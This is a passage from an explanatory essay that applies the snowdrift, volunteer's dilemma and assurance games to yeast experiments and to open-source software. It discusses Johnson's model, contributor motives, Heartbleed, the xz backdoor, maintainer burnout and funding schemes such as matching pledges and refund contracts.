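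MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, explain that the enzyme stays close to the cell that makes it, so producers get a disproportionate share of the sugar. When producers are rare, there is little free sugar, and the benefit of this share outweighs the burden of making the enzyme. When producers are common, a non-producer can get plenty of sugar from its neighbours without making the enzyme.

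They measured that cost by growing the two types together without sucrose, in conditions that still made the producers secrete the enzyme. Non-producers had a 4% advantage. On plates with sucrose, a population of producers alone grew about 20% faster than a population of non-producers alone. The non-producers could still grow because they can absorb some sucrose directly, though less efficiently.

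When MacLean and colleagues grew mixtures of the two, producers did better the rarer they were. From these results they estimated that the population would settle at 38% producers when the cells were well mixed, and at 46% when the two types were more separated. This is much more direct evidence of a stable mixture than the Lausanne experiment provides, because they changed the share of producers and saw the advantage change with it. The 48% contribution rate among students might be an equilibrium or a coincidence.

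The experiment also turned up something that the simple snowdrift game rules out. When drivers meet at random and share the work, the average payoff is highest if everyone digs. The yeast populations instead grew largest when they included some non-producers. MacLean and colleagues built a model of the cells' chemistry to find out why, and traced the effect to three features:

- Cells use glucose wastefully when there is a lot of it. A population made up only of producers releases the sugar in one short burst, while a few non-producers make the supply lower and longer-lasting.
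- Producers go on making the enzyme after the sucrose has run out, like drivers who keep shoveling once the road is clear.
- The cells aren't perfectly mixed, so the producers are more exposed to the burst of glucose.

In the model, removing any one of these restored the usual result. MacLean and colleagues could test two of the three in the laboratory. The advantage of a mixture disappeared when there was very little sucrose, a condition in which cells waste hardly any glucose. It also disappeared in well-shaken flasks.

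A mixture of producers and cheats does best if T + S is larger than 2R, as it is for the drivers who have to walk to a farm and gain nothing from a second walker. "Cheat" is then a poor name for a cell that makes the whole population larger. But in the model, the population settles at a mixture that does better than producers alone and worse than the best mixture, so what is good for a cell still conflicts with what is good for the population.

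The payoffs can also change with crowding. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* (2026) studied another yeast, in which some cells form clusters that sink quickly. Single cells can attach themselves to the clusters and sink with them without the burden of forming one. These single cells do well in dense populations, where they often bump into clusters, but in sparse populations they rarely attach to one, even if the proportions of the two types are the same. The usual snowdrift equations include the share of contributors but not the population density, so they would not capture this effect.

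### From experiments to real contributions

Experimenters choose the payoffs in a laboratory game, but outside the laboratory the main uncertainty is usually which game people are playing. The Lausanne experiment shows that people contribute more when a lone contributor still benefits overall, but it can't show that any particular task outside the laboratory has such payoffs. According to *Why humans might help strangers*, most laboratory studies of human cooperation have assumed the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so much of what researchers know about voluntary contribution comes from a game in which a player always does better by not contributing.

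The volunteer's dilemma experiments give good reason to doubt that large groups must fail to find a volunteer. But volunteers in these experiments gave up very little, such as a few euros or a quarter of an hour. Someone who volunteers once by mistake, or for the pleasure of it, may not do so every week for years. The online workers also couldn't see whether someone had already done the job. People who could see this would duplicate less work but would have a reason to wait, as Babcock's groups did until the last few seconds.

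Diekmann's results suggest that the likely volunteer is the person with the most to gain or the least to lose, rather than an average member of the group. This holds only if the others can tell who that person is, and outside a laboratory nobody tells them what each member stands to gain or lose.

The yeast experiments are less like human life, but they are more like identifying a game in the field, because the biologists had to measure the payoffs rather than assign them. They checked what a contributor gains when contributors are rare, and whether that gain shrinks as contributors become common. The equivalent evidence for people who provide a shared good would be that someone steps in when a job is left undone and stops when someone else takes it over. A high level of contribution isn't enough to identify a snowdrift game, because generous people in a prisoner's dilemma could also contribute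 a lot.

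## Is open-source software a snowdrift game?

Anyone may read, change and share the source code (the text that programmers write) of open-source software, such as the Linux operating system and the Firefox web browser. Users pay nothing for a copy, and many of the programmers are unpaid.

All software is partly a public good, because one person's use leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Bitzer, Schrettl and Schröder (2004) explain in *Intrinsic Motivation in Open Source Software Development* that an open licence meets the other condition, that nobody is excluded. Open licences let anyone copy and change the code, and some, such as the GNU General Public License, require every modified version to carry the same terms. Schwarz and Takhteyev (2009) add in *Half a Century of Public Software Institutions* that it is hard to exclude others from source code in any case, because a company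 that has seen another's code can reuse parts of it in ways that are difficult to prove in court.

In *The Inverse Commons*, the programmer Eric Raymond argues that users who never look at the code are almost no burden to a project, apart from asking some silly questions on its mailing lists. Open-source software therefore doesn't have the herdsmen's problem of overuse, but too little work may go into writing and repairing it.

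### From a blocked road to a bug

Suppose a bug keeps crashing the servers of two web-hosting firms. A fix is worth $300 to each firm and takes $200 of a programmer's time. Here b is the value of working software to one user, and c is the cost of writing or repairing it. Like a driver at the snowdrift, each firm is willing to do the job alone but is better off if the other does it.

When two programmers fix the same bug separately, each does the whole job and the second fix adds nothing. Much open-source work is therefore more like the walk to the farm than the digging, which two people can share.

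Open-source software also differs from the snowdrift game in that a firm can fix its own copy and keep the fix private, while a driver can't clear the road without clearing it for everybody. Publishing the fix is a separate decision. If tidying up and submitting the fix costs $10 and gains the firm nothing, that decision is a small prisoner's dilemma. But a firm with a private fix has to add it again to every new version of the software. If that costs $15 each time, the firm does better to publish.

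Schwarz and Takhteyev think people who write software for their own needs often lose little or nothing by sharing it. *Open Sourcing as a Profit-Maximizing Strategy for Downstream Firms* makes a similar argument about companies that jointly design something they would otherwise have to buy. Keeping free riders out would cost the companies money, and letting them in brings benefits. Raymond gives more weight to the effort of sharing, and thinks the trouble of submitting a fix explains more of the free riding in open source than the number of users does.

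Many well-known projects began because their creators needed the software themselves. Bitzer and colleagues mention Linus Torvalds, who started Linux because he wanted a version of the Unix operating system for his PC, and Donald Knuth, who wrote TeX because he wanted a convenient way to typeset documents. Such needs vary between users. Bessen (2008) argues in *Open Source Software* that standard products can't cover everything people want from complex software, and that open code lets them build the rest. A programmer with an unusual need has nobody else to wait for, so the standoff of the snowdrift game doesn't arise for that task.

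### Johnson's model

Johnson (2002), in *Open Source Software*, modelled a group of programmers who all use a program and could each write an improvement to it. Mohammadi (2020), in *Contribution to Open-Source Product Development*, restates the model in a few symbols. The improvement is worth v to a programmer and would cost that programmer c to write. The programmer thinks that somebody else will write it with probability π. Writing it yields v − c and waiting yields πv on average, so the programmer writes it if

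c/v ≤ 1 − π.

The ratio of cost to value must be no larger than the chance that nobody else does the job. The model is a volunteer's dilemma in which each person knows only their own costs and benefits.

For example, suppose a new feature takes 10 hours to write and would save each programmer between 0 and 40 hours, with every value equally likely. In equilibrium, a programmer writes the feature if it would save them more than some cutoff t. A programmer at the cutoff is indifferent between writing it and leaving it to the others, so in a group of N, t(t/40)^(N−1) = 10.

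| Programmers | Hours the feature must save its writer | Chance that a given programmer writes it | Chance that nobody does | Average hours it would save the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 25% | 40 |
| 10 | 35 | 13% | 25% | 200 |
| 100 | 39.4 | 1.4% | 25% | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 39.9 | 0.14% | 25% | 20,000 |

With a thousand programmers, 10 hours of work on a feature would save about 20,000 hours, yet there is a 25% chance that nobody writes it and a 40% chance that at least two do, which wastes the extra work. As the group grows, programmers rely more on each other, and only those who need the feature most still write it. *Economics of Open Source Software* (Johnson 2001), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that both the amount of effort and its distribution are generally inefficient.

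The chance of failure is 25% for every group size only because of the values in this example. If half of the programmers had no use for the feature, the chance would fall from 62.5% with one programmer towards 25% in a large group. If the feature would save everyone at least 20 hours, the chance would rise from zero towards 25% as the group grew. As with the drivers who know only their own costs, the limit is the lowest possible ratio of cost to benefit, here 10/40.

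Johnson uses the model to explain why programmers leave some useful programs unwritten. No one writes an improvement that takes more effort than it is worth to any single programmer, however many people want it. The people who want it may also be unable to write it. An accountant might gladly spend 50 hours to get clearer menus, but someone who can't program would need about 1,000, and the programmers who could do it in 10 don't mind the old menus.

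Schwarz and Takhteyev observed in 2009 that the ten leading programming languages all had open-source versions, while none of the ten leading computer games did. That fits Johnson's model, since programmers need languages for their work. Many programmers also play games, but a big game costs far more to make than it is worth to any one player. Schwarz and Takhteyev themselves argue that a business that builds on closed software depends on the seller for every later change, so the seller can charge heavily. Businesses build on languages and databases, but not on games.

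Dividing a program into modules, parts that people can write separately, can make an equal split of the work stable. Suppose the $200 job for the two hosting firms consists of two $100 modules, each worth $150 to each firm. Each module is then its own snowdrift game. If each firm writes one, both end up with $200, and neither gains by stopping, because it would lose $150 to save $100. The firms can therefore sustain an equal split, which the two drivers could not do in a single winter, although one firm writing both modules is still an equilibrium too. *The Architecture of Participation* finds in a more general model that modular code reduces free riding, because developers have valuable work to exchange. In Johnson's model, however, whether modules increase development depends on whether the number of programmers exceeds a critical size.

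Mohammadi objects that nothing in Johnson's model is specific to software, since it would apply equally well to witnesses deciding whether to report a crime. The model also covers only a single contribution, whereas a project needs thousands. In practice, users report problems publicly as "issues" and learn from the discussion how hard each one is and who could solve it. That should reduce duplication and waiting. Mohammadi also suggests that people who can't solve their own problem may work on an easier one, hoping that this frees somebody more skilled to solve theirs.

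### Waiting for someone else to write it

Bitzer and colleagues describe the one-off choice of whether to write a program as a game of chicken. If programmers can wait, it becomes a war of attrition. As with the two drivers and the snowplough, a final date can end the waiting at once. Programmers face such a date because they will change jobs or their skills will become obsolete.

If software takes c hours to write and would save a programmer z hours a month until month T, the programmer is willing to start writing it only before month T − c/z, assuming they value future hours as much as present ones. After that, it would save them less time than it took to write. Suppose the software takes 40 hours to write. Ana would save 5 hours a month but leaves in 24 months, so she is willing to write it until month 16. Ben would save only 2 hours a month but is staying for 48 months, so he is willing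 until month 28. Ana knows that Ben would still write it after month 16, so she can wait for him. Ben knows this and writes it immediately, although Ana would save more time in total (120 hours against 96).

The model predicts that open-source programmers will be young, patient and skilled, and will have a personal use for what they write. Bitzer and colleagues find that this matches surveys of the time, but the match is weak evidence because young people also have the most to gain from impressing an employer. The model rules out delay only if everyone knows everyone else's costs and plans, which Mohammadi considers too strong an assumption even for a community this open. Myatt and Wallace show that the volunteer need not be the person with the lowest cost, and give open-source software as a modern application.

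*Waiting for F/OSS* (Stenborg, 2004) models a program whose modules differ in how much attention they attract. Programmers may rush to write a prominent module for the reputation it earns them, even though they could wait for someone else to write it. Someone may also take on an obscure module while a prominent one is still available, just to get the whole program finished sooner.

### Three tasks in one project

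A single project can involve several of these games. Suppose its users face three jobs:

- A bug fix costs $5,000 and is worth $8,000 to each of two hosting firms.
- A routine security review costs $50,000 and is worth $40 to each of 5,000 firms, or $200,000 in total. Each firm could pay $10, and every dollar buys a little more reviewing.
- A rewrite costs $300,000 and is worth $150,000 to each of three firms. Each can pay $100,000, and half a rewrite is useless.

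The table gives what a firm gains by paying, compared with not paying.

| Task | If nobody else pays | If everybody else pays | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | $3,000 | −$5,000 | Snowdrift |
| Security review | −$9.99 | −$9.99 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Rewrite | −$100,000 | $50,000 | Assurance game |

One of the hosting firms will probably fix the bug, though each may wait a while for another to do it. No firm will pay for the review, because the $10 it spends would return it less than a cent, although each of the 5,000 firms would be $30 better off if they all paid. The rewrite will go ahead if each of the three firms trusts the other two to pay.

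Which game the firms play depends on the users as well as the task. If one of the 5,000 firms is a bank that could lose $80,000 through an undiscovered flaw, it will pay for the whole review itself. If a fourth firm wants the rewrite and three are still enough to pay for it, each of the four can hope to free-ride on the other three.

Answering users' questions can also be an assurance game. Athey and Ellison's *Dynamics of Open Source Movements* models programmers who have benefited from open-source software and publish their own improvements in return. In this model, a project that needs its users to help each other can get stuck at zero quality, with too few users to provide the help that would attract more.

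### Other reasons to write free software

The best-known alternative to the snowdrift account is Lerner and Tirole's argument, in *The Simple Economics of Open Source* (2000), that programmers contribute largely to show their ability to future employers and to earn the respect of their peers. Others point to enjoyment, salaries, or the sale of related products. *Guarding the Commons* describes a version of this idea in which contributors receive private benefits that free riders don't.

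These motives fit into the same payoffs if we separate rewards that depend on the job getting done from rewards that depend on who does it. A company that sells Linux servers gains from a repair to Linux whoever makes it, so its extra sales belong in b. A reputation goes only to the person who did the work, so we count that kind of reward separately, as w. Suppose a program is worth 150 to a programmer and costs 200 to write. If w is below 50, the programmer never writes it. If w is between 50 and 200, the programmer writes it only if nobody else will. If w is above 200, the programmer writes it whether or not someone else will.

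Bitzer and colleagues' model has the same three ranges, with enjoyment and the pleasure of giving as the reward. A moderate private reward can therefore create a snowdrift game rather than replace one, by making a job worthwhile for a programmer who would otherwise not do it.

Surveys suggest that enjoyment is the most common motive for contributing. In *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021), 91% of respondents said they contributed for fun, 85% out of altruism and 80% out of kinship with other contributors, while answers about their own use of the software were mixed. In *A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development* (2024), 48% reported a strong wish for recognition, and 41% of those who answered a question about pay said they were paid a salary for the work. But someone who loves programming still has to choose what to work on, and may choose whatever is broken on their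 own computer. Similarly, an employer may pay someone to contribute because the company needs the fix.

*Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026), a meta-analysis, compares eight motives but counts "reciprocity and own use" as a single motive. In the snowdrift game these are nearly opposites, because when others contribute, someone who needs the software has less reason to contribute and someone who returns favours has more.

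Developers' behaviour is better evidence of their motives than their survey answers. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024, *Career Concerns As Public Good*) followed about 22,900 developers and found that those who moved for a job were markedly more active while they were looking for it. The extra activity went to visible projects and to programming languages that employers value, and less to code with a direct use. This is good evidence that reputation matters, but it explains the extra work during a job search, not the same people's contributions at other times.

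There are two older objections to reputation as the main explanation. Bitzer and colleagues counted 86,873 projects on one hosting site in 2004, most too obscure for any employer to notice. Schwarz and Takhteyev point out that aspiring novelists also need to prove their talent, but haven't produced a large supply of free novels.

The explanations differ most clearly in what contributors should do when their circumstances change:

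| Change | Own need | Reputation | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else takes over the job | Stops | Moves to another visible job | Continues if it is still fun |
| The contributor no longer uses the software | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| The contributor gets a better job | Continues | Does less | Continues |
| A dull but necessary job is left undone | Does it | Leaves it, unless people will notice | Leaves it |

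Tools that write code from a description may provide another test. They lower c, so people acting on their own need should contribute more. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) predicts the opposite, because the same tools reduce the user engagement that rewards maintainers, the people who keep a project working, reviewed and secure. This prediction comes from a model rather than an observed decline. If contributions did fall as code became easier to write, that would suggest that rewards had motivated contributors more than their own need.

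### Snowdrift.coop and the hawks

Snowdrift.coop, a platform for funding open-source projects and other free works, takes its name from the game and explains that "nobody wants to take on the burden alone". That is true of both the drivers and the players in a prisoner's dilemma, but unlike those players, either driver would take on the burden alone if necessary.

The platform's pledge is designed for people who wouldn't contribute alone. Each patron promises a tenth of a cent a month for every other patron who joins. With 1,000 patrons, each pays about $1 and the project gets about $1,000. With 5,000, each pays about $5 and the project gets about $25,000. Patrons give more when others give, whereas a driver in the snowdrift game who expects the other to shovel stays in the car. The pledge suits an assurance game like the rewrite, where people hold back for fear of contributing alone.

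Matching does less for the security review. Someone who joins 1,000 patrons pays $1 and draws another $1 from the rest, so the project gains $2. At the review's rate of return, that $2 is worth about a sixth of a cent to the new patron. People may still join out of generosity, but even with matching they get back far less than they pay.

Laurie Voss, who spent five years at npm, a company that distributes open-source packages, applies the hawk-dove game to an owner's choice of licence. Writing as Seldo (2026), in *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to*, Voss calls closed software the hawk, because its owner withholds the code and charges for it, and open software the dove. The owners compete for money, users and developers' attention. In the contribution game, the players are users deciding whether to do some work. A company can make either choice without the other, for example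 by publishing all its own code and never repairing anybody else's.

Voss's main examples don't fit the hawk-dove game very well. In that game, a lone hawk among doves should do best. But when the companies behind Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis restricted their licences between 2021 and 2024, others forked the last open version, continuing it under a new name. Elasticsearch and Redis later went back to open licences. If restricting open code nearly always fails, openness is the better choice for such projects, and there is no stable mixture. Voss's broader picture, in which free software has most of the users and closed software most of the profit, is closer to a mixture of hawks and doves.

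The forks are better evidence for the snowdrift game. Amazon was selling Elasticsearch as a service, and when the company that developed it restricted the code, Amazon started a fork. It had been content to let somebody else maintain the software, but took on the work when it would otherwise have had to go without.

### A few people do most of the work

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) estimated the value of widely used open-source software by combining a census of the open-source code inside companies' products with data on the code that runs companies' websites, as The Decoder reports. Writing all of it again once would cost about $4.2 billion, according to the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*. Seldo also cites the study's estimates that companies would have to spend $8.8 trillion to replace the software if it disappeared, and that 5% of developers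 produced 96% of that value. According to another count that Seldo cites, 136 people were responsible for over four-fifths of the code in the fifty most popular packages.

*Questioning the value of open source software* criticizes the estimate because it depends heavily on which programming languages are included, especially Go, and because the working paper doesn't link to open data. The 96% also measures value rather than effort. If two people each work 100 hours, one on a package used by a million companies and the other on a package used by ten, the first produces nearly all the value with half the work.

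The snowdrift game would lead us to expect contributions to be concentrated among a few people. In its pure equilibria one person does the job and everyone else benefits, and in Johnson's model only the programmers with the greatest need contribute in a large group. But several other explanations predict the same thing. A few enthusiasts may enjoy the work much more than others do, or a few companies may pay for it. Schwarz and Takhteyev cite an estimate that employees of just five companies made 32% of the changes in one release of Linux. Someone who already knows the code can also fix the next bug with less effort than a newcomer, and so keeps fixing bugs. Even a prisoner's dilemma would produce concentration if 5% of the players were generous and the rest were not.

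Voss believes that when one maintainer burns out, another usually takes over, and that this keeps the system stable. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) cites a study of 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, which hosts much open-source development. Developers had abandoned 315 of them (16%). New core developers revived 128 of the abandoned projects, and the other 187 did not recover.

Somebody stepped in about 41% of the time, as the snowdrift game predicts for software that is worth its whole upkeep to at least one user. The 187 projects that nobody took over are harder to interpret. Perhaps no single user needed them enough to take on the upkeep, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or several did and each waited for another. Their users may also have switched to something better, leaving nobody with a reason to maintain the old project. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to find out how many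 people still depended on each project when its developers left, and what a year of maintenance would have cost.

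## How well does voluntary funding sustain open-source software?

Most people who maintain open-source software don't earn a living from it. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports that 60% of the more than 400 maintainers surveyed in mid-2024 described themselves as unpaid hobbyists. That question made them choose one label. When another let them select several sources of income, only 47% said they received nothing. The difference may well come from maintainers who receive small donations, such as $20 a month, and still call the work a hobby.

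According to a news report on the survey, *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior*, a quarter of respondents received donations and 24% did the work as part of a salaried job. The sample probably includes more paid people than usual, because 19% got money from Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers. About 16% of respondents were unpaid and didn't want pay.

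### Projects that rest on one or two people

*Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026), an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware, reported that nearly half of critical open-source software depends on one or two maintainers. The figure appears to come from *The people holding up the internet*, a sheets.works study of 23 projects that phones, browsers and servers rely on. In 11 of them, only one or two people had made at least ten changes between October 2025 and October 2026.

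The time zone database is a text file that about four billion phones use to work out the local time. Paul Eggert, who teaches computer science at UCLA, maintains it in his spare time and made 218 of its 251 changes in one year. In the snowdrift game, he is the driver who always digs. Apple and Google would surely maintain the file themselves if Eggert stopped, rather than sell phones that show the wrong time, but neither has to while he does it.

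Sheets.works chose the 23 projects by hand, so "nearly half" isn't an estimate for critical software in general. Broader counts also show many projects relying on a few people. Census III, a survey of open-source code, found that four or fewer developers write 80% of the changes in 64% of the most widely used projects, according to Actu Alt Plus' *4 mainteneurs ou moins signent 80 % des commits* (2026). BMann Consulting's *Open Source is one person* quotes an August 2025 count in which about half of the 13,000 most downloaded npm packages had a single maintainer. These counts don't separate neglected projects from finished ones, which may need only a few changes a year.

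### What companies give

Sentry, a company that sells error-tracking software, raised its annual budget for open source from $750,000 to $1 million in October 2026. Miricioiu's *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* (2026) explains the split. About half, $495,000, went through a service that traces which packages a company uses and pays their maintainers. Foundations and similar organizations got $305,000, including $60,000 for the Python Software Foundation (Linuxiac, *Sentry Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers*, 2026). The remaining $200,000 went to critical packages and to individual developers and projects, often in amounts of $5,000, which buys 50 hours of work at $100 an hour.

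Sentry also started the Open Source Pledge, whose members promise to pay maintainers directly, at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ, and to publish what they paid. The PHP Foundation (2024) described these terms when it backed the scheme at its launch. Members had paid $4.5 million by January 2026, according to Whitacre's *Another year, another $750,000 to Open Source maintainers* (2026). The total had reached $7.2 million by late October, according to RedMonk's interview with the organizer, *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026).

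At the minimum rate, $7.2 million covers 3,600 developers for one year. Some of that money isn't new, because Sentry was making large gifts before the Pledge existed. If the total includes Sentry's gifts of $750,000 for 2025 and $1 million for 2026, those two make up almost a quarter of it. Most members also give much less than Sentry. For example, the software company Prefect gave $40,000 to 12 recipients in 2026 (Streed, 2026, *Prefect's open source sponsorship*).

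The largest sum comes from GitHub's sponsorship programme, which lets anyone pay a maintainer directly. Sponsors have given more than $100 million in total. The first $10 million took nearly two years and the latest $10 million took five months (GitHub's *$100 million for open source*), a pace of about $24 million a year. Split equally among the more than 70,000 maintainers and organizations the programme has supported, that would be around $340 each a year.

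Willing companies also have trouble finding out whom to pay. Miricioiu told RedMonk that firms kept asking which maintainers they depended on, and that the available records had many gaps, since a program may contain someone else's compiled code without it being listed anywhere. Individual donors have a different problem. Aaron Wolf, the founder of Snowdrift.coop, points out in Linux Magazine's *The Funding Dilemma* that a website asking a new user to donate already has other donors, so a small gift "makes basically no difference". He thinks people who give anyway give just enough to feel good.

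### Heartbleed

In April 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. A large share of the web's secure sites relied on OpenSSL, but its small team had been receiving only about $2,000 a year in donations, according to Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects* (2026). Within two months the Linux Foundation had raised $5.4 million, and OpenSSL got paid developers and a security audit.

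Before Heartbleed, many companies would have gained even if they had paid for all of OpenSSL's upkeep themselves. Suppose a full-time developer costs $200,000 a year, and a bank would lose $2 million if someone stole its keys through a flaw the developer would have caught. The cost c is then a tenth of the benefit b. In a volunteer's dilemma with many such banks, the chance that nobody pays is only about 10%. The theory therefore allows for OpenSSL's underfunding, but makes it an unlikely outcome.

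A better explanation is that the companies didn't know nobody was checking the code. Drivers can see a snowdrift, but unreviewed software works as well as reviewed software until someone attacks it. A company that assumes others are checking the code has no reason to check it too. After Heartbleed showed that this assumption was wrong, companies quickly contributed money, as players in a snowdrift game should when they learn that nobody is digging. But they shared the cost through a fund, and no single firm covered all of it. That would also fit an assurance game, in which each firm pays because the others do.

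### The xz backdoor

Lasse Collin maintained the compression tool xz by himself. Every iPhone and almost every Linux server uses it. In June 2022 he told the project's mailing list that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do, and reminded readers that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Accounts under two names had been complaining there for months about the slow progress. Meanwhile, someone using a third name, Jia Tan, kept submitting good patches, and Collin trusted them with more and more control over the project.

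By 2023 Jia Tan was doing most of the work, with 304 changes to Collin's 172, according to sheets.works. Two versions that Jia Tan published in February 2024 contained a backdoor, a secret way into Linux servers. The Microsoft engineer Andres Freund discovered it at the end of March, after noticing that logins were using too much processor time. Most Linux systems hadn't yet shipped the new versions. Nobody has found out who Jia Tan is, and Mastronardi (2026) argues in *Half a Second*, a book about the case, that nobody may ever find out.

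Up to a point, xz followed the snowdrift game. The only contributor could no longer keep up, and somebody else took over much of the work. But in the game, people clear the road because they want to use it, whereas Jia Tan contributed two years of useful fixes to gain access to other people's servers. This takes less work when honest volunteers are scarce, since a maintainer who has waited years for help is in a poor position to turn it down.

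The aftermath of the xz backdoor was very different from Heartbleed's. Collin is maintaining xz alone again and wrote 97% of the changes in 2025. Linux Stans reports that the study of 23 projects found no new funding for xz, although the study checked only four public funding sources and would have missed a private arrangement. One likely reason is that Freund caught the backdoor early, so companies lost almost nothing. Another is that Collin came back, and while he does the work, everyone else's best response is to leave it to him.

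### When a maintainer disappears or asks for money

Denis Pushkarev's absence from core-js comes closer to an experiment. His package lets new JavaScript code run in old browsers, and by his count about half of the thousand busiest websites use it. In 2019 he was working on it full time without pay, so he asked for donations and raised $57 a month. He then added a message asking for help or a job, which appeared whenever somebody installed the package. Millions of developers saw it, and many complained.

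In January 2020 Pushkarev went to prison for about ten months after a fatal road accident. Sheets.works found almost no changes to core-js in that time, although downloads nearly doubled. So nobody stepped in when the one contributor stopped. This is limited evidence that voluntary contribution fails, because the existing version kept working and ten months without improvements may not have harmed any one company enough to make it act. Someone might have stepped in after several years.

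Todd Miller had better luck with sudo, the command that gives a user administrator rights on a Mac or a Linux server. He made all but one of its 5,409 changes between 2008 and 2018. In February 2026 he wrote on his website that he was looking for a sponsor, and the news site The Register reported it. The project's budget then reached about $61,700 a year, the most of any one-person project in the study. Thousands of companies had relied on sudo for decades and needed it no more than before, but they had now learned that nobody else was paying for it.

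### Is the system stable or breaking down?

Laurie Voss, writing as Seldo, cites this turnover of exhausted maintainers to argue that open source is stable, at "a level of human cost we've collectively decided to put up with". Voss adds that if it were going to collapse, it would have done so by now. The surveys partly support this view. They found that 60% of maintainers were unpaid in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and that nearly 60% have quit or thought about quitting.

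Some of the largest users of open source describe the situation differently. The governing board of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, says in *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) that the way registries get their money is "no longer sustainable". A registry, such as npm or Python's PyPI, is a service from which programmers and their automated tools download packages. Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and other firms write in Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* that AI has "collapsed the previous equilibrium" between attackers and defenders.

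These claims conflict less than they seem to. The Akrites letter describes an equilibrium between people who break into software and people who protect it, while Voss means one between people who contribute and people who don't. The board is writing about the cost of running servers. All three agree that upkeep now costs more.

Voss blames speed, because a package can become essential to other companies within weeks of its release and attackers exploit a flaw in a popular one within days. According to the Akrites letter, an expert used to take weeks to find a serious flaw in a major project, whereas a machine now takes minutes and often finds several in one pass. The Linux kernel is getting record numbers of vulnerabilities, about 2,000 per release, and Linux Magazine reports that they are overwhelming its developers.

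AI-written code also adds to the load, because a maintainer still has to review it. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, relays a warning about this from authors at the Association for Computing Machinery. One part of the Linux kernel project now rejects patches made with AI unless they are valid security fixes. AI has therefore reduced one part of c, the work of writing a change, and increased another, the work of deciding which changes to accept, which falls on the one or two people who know the code.

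Registries have a similar problem. Downloads grow by 30% to 50% a year while funding stays flat, according to OpenSSF. At 40% growth, the money available per download halves in two years. Registry staff also had to deal with 1.8 million malicious packages in the first part of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Registry teams are also tiny. *Package registry economics*, a 2026 FOSDEM conference talk, describes a large registry run by seven people, two of whom are "kind of paid".

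It is less clear that the rewards of the work have fallen. Among maintainers who had quit or considered it, 51% said they had lost interest and 44% that they were burned out (Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*). The share who blamed poor pay rose from 32% to 38%, but the share who said the work took too much time fell from 44% to 36%. These answers date from 2024, so we can't learn much from them about the flood of reports since then.

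A stable equilibrium can get worse without becoming unstable. In a volunteer's dilemma with a very large number of players, the chance that nobody does a job is close to c/b, where c is the cost of doing the job and b is its benefit to each user. If upkeep goes from 20% to 40% of what it is worth to each user, that chance also rises from 20% to 40% and stays there. If c rises above b, no user has a reason to do the job alone. Voss is probably right that the system was stable at the old costs, but its long survival is weak evidence of what will happen at the new ones.

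### Whether money helps

All the proposed remedies involve money, but some maintainers doubt that money is what they lack. External Secrets Operator, which many large companies use to manage passwords and keys, had corporate sponsors but still froze its updates after four maintainers burned out, leaving one active contributor. "Money doesn't write code, review pull requests, or manage releases," its maintainers said in a statement quoted in Roaming Pigs' *Open Source Maintainer Burnout*.

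But money can buy the time of someone who does those things. In the 2024 survey, 82% of professional maintainers, who earn most or all of their income from this work, spent more than 20 hours a week on it, while 78% of unpaid hobbyists spent ten hours or less. Paid maintainers were also 55% more likely to follow recognized security practices. Part of the difference must come from selection, because people who want to maintain software full time look for someone to pay them. But few people can work 20 hours a week for nothing, even if they want to, so a salary seems much more likely to help than an occasional payment of $5,000.

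### Pledges with a refund

Suppose a library needs a security audit that costs $100,000 and is worth $15,000 to each of 20 companies. If every dollar buys a little more auditing, a company that gives $5,000 gets back only $750 worth of security, so none of them gives. Suppose an organizer then asks each company to pledge $5,000, on the condition that nobody pays unless all 20 pledge. A company that refuses can no longer free ride, because its refusal stops the audit. If the other 19 pledge, it gains $10,000 by pledging too. If any of them refuses, it pays nothing.

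The weakness is that all 20 companies must pledge. If every company intends to, but each has a 5% chance of missing the deadline or losing the email, all 20 pledges come in only 36% of the time.

The organizer could instead accept as few as 16 pledges and split the cost among however many companies join. With the same 5% chance of a slip, the audit would go ahead 99.7% of the time. But each company that expects this has a reason to free ride, because the audit can go ahead without a few of them. Its pledge would cost it about $5,250 and would decide the outcome about 1% of the time, a chance worth $168 on average.

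The organizer could make the strict version more attractive by paying each pledger a bonus of, say, $500 if the appeal fails. Economists call this a dominant assurance contract, because pledging is then the better choice whatever the others do. The bonus doesn't help with lost emails, and the organizer could owe up to $9,500 after a failure.

The argument for refunds in open source rests mostly on theory. The practical objection is that refunds suit one-off jobs, such as an audit, better than ongoing maintenance. Linux Magazine reports that Wolf's team reviewed more than 700 crowdfunding and donation sites and concluded that most of them have this limitation. An organizer could repeat the appeal every year, but would have to persuade all 20 companies each time. Refunds also don't prevent displacement. A company with a fixed open-source budget may take its $5,000 for the audit from what it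 was giving to another project.

### Matching

Under Snowdrift.coop's matching pledge, each new patron makes all the others give more, so total funding grows with the square of the number of patrons. Patrons also set a spending limit, and their pledges stop counting when that money runs out.

Because total funding grows with the square of the number of patrons, a small project raises very little. At a tenth of a cent per patron, a hundred patrons pay 10 cents each, for a total of $10 a month. It would take 239 patrons to reach the $57 that Pushkarev got by simply asking, and about 2,240 to pay a developer $5,000 a month. The design removes the risk of being the only one to pay a lot, but early patrons' money achieves almost nothing, so the project needs people who believe that many more will follow.

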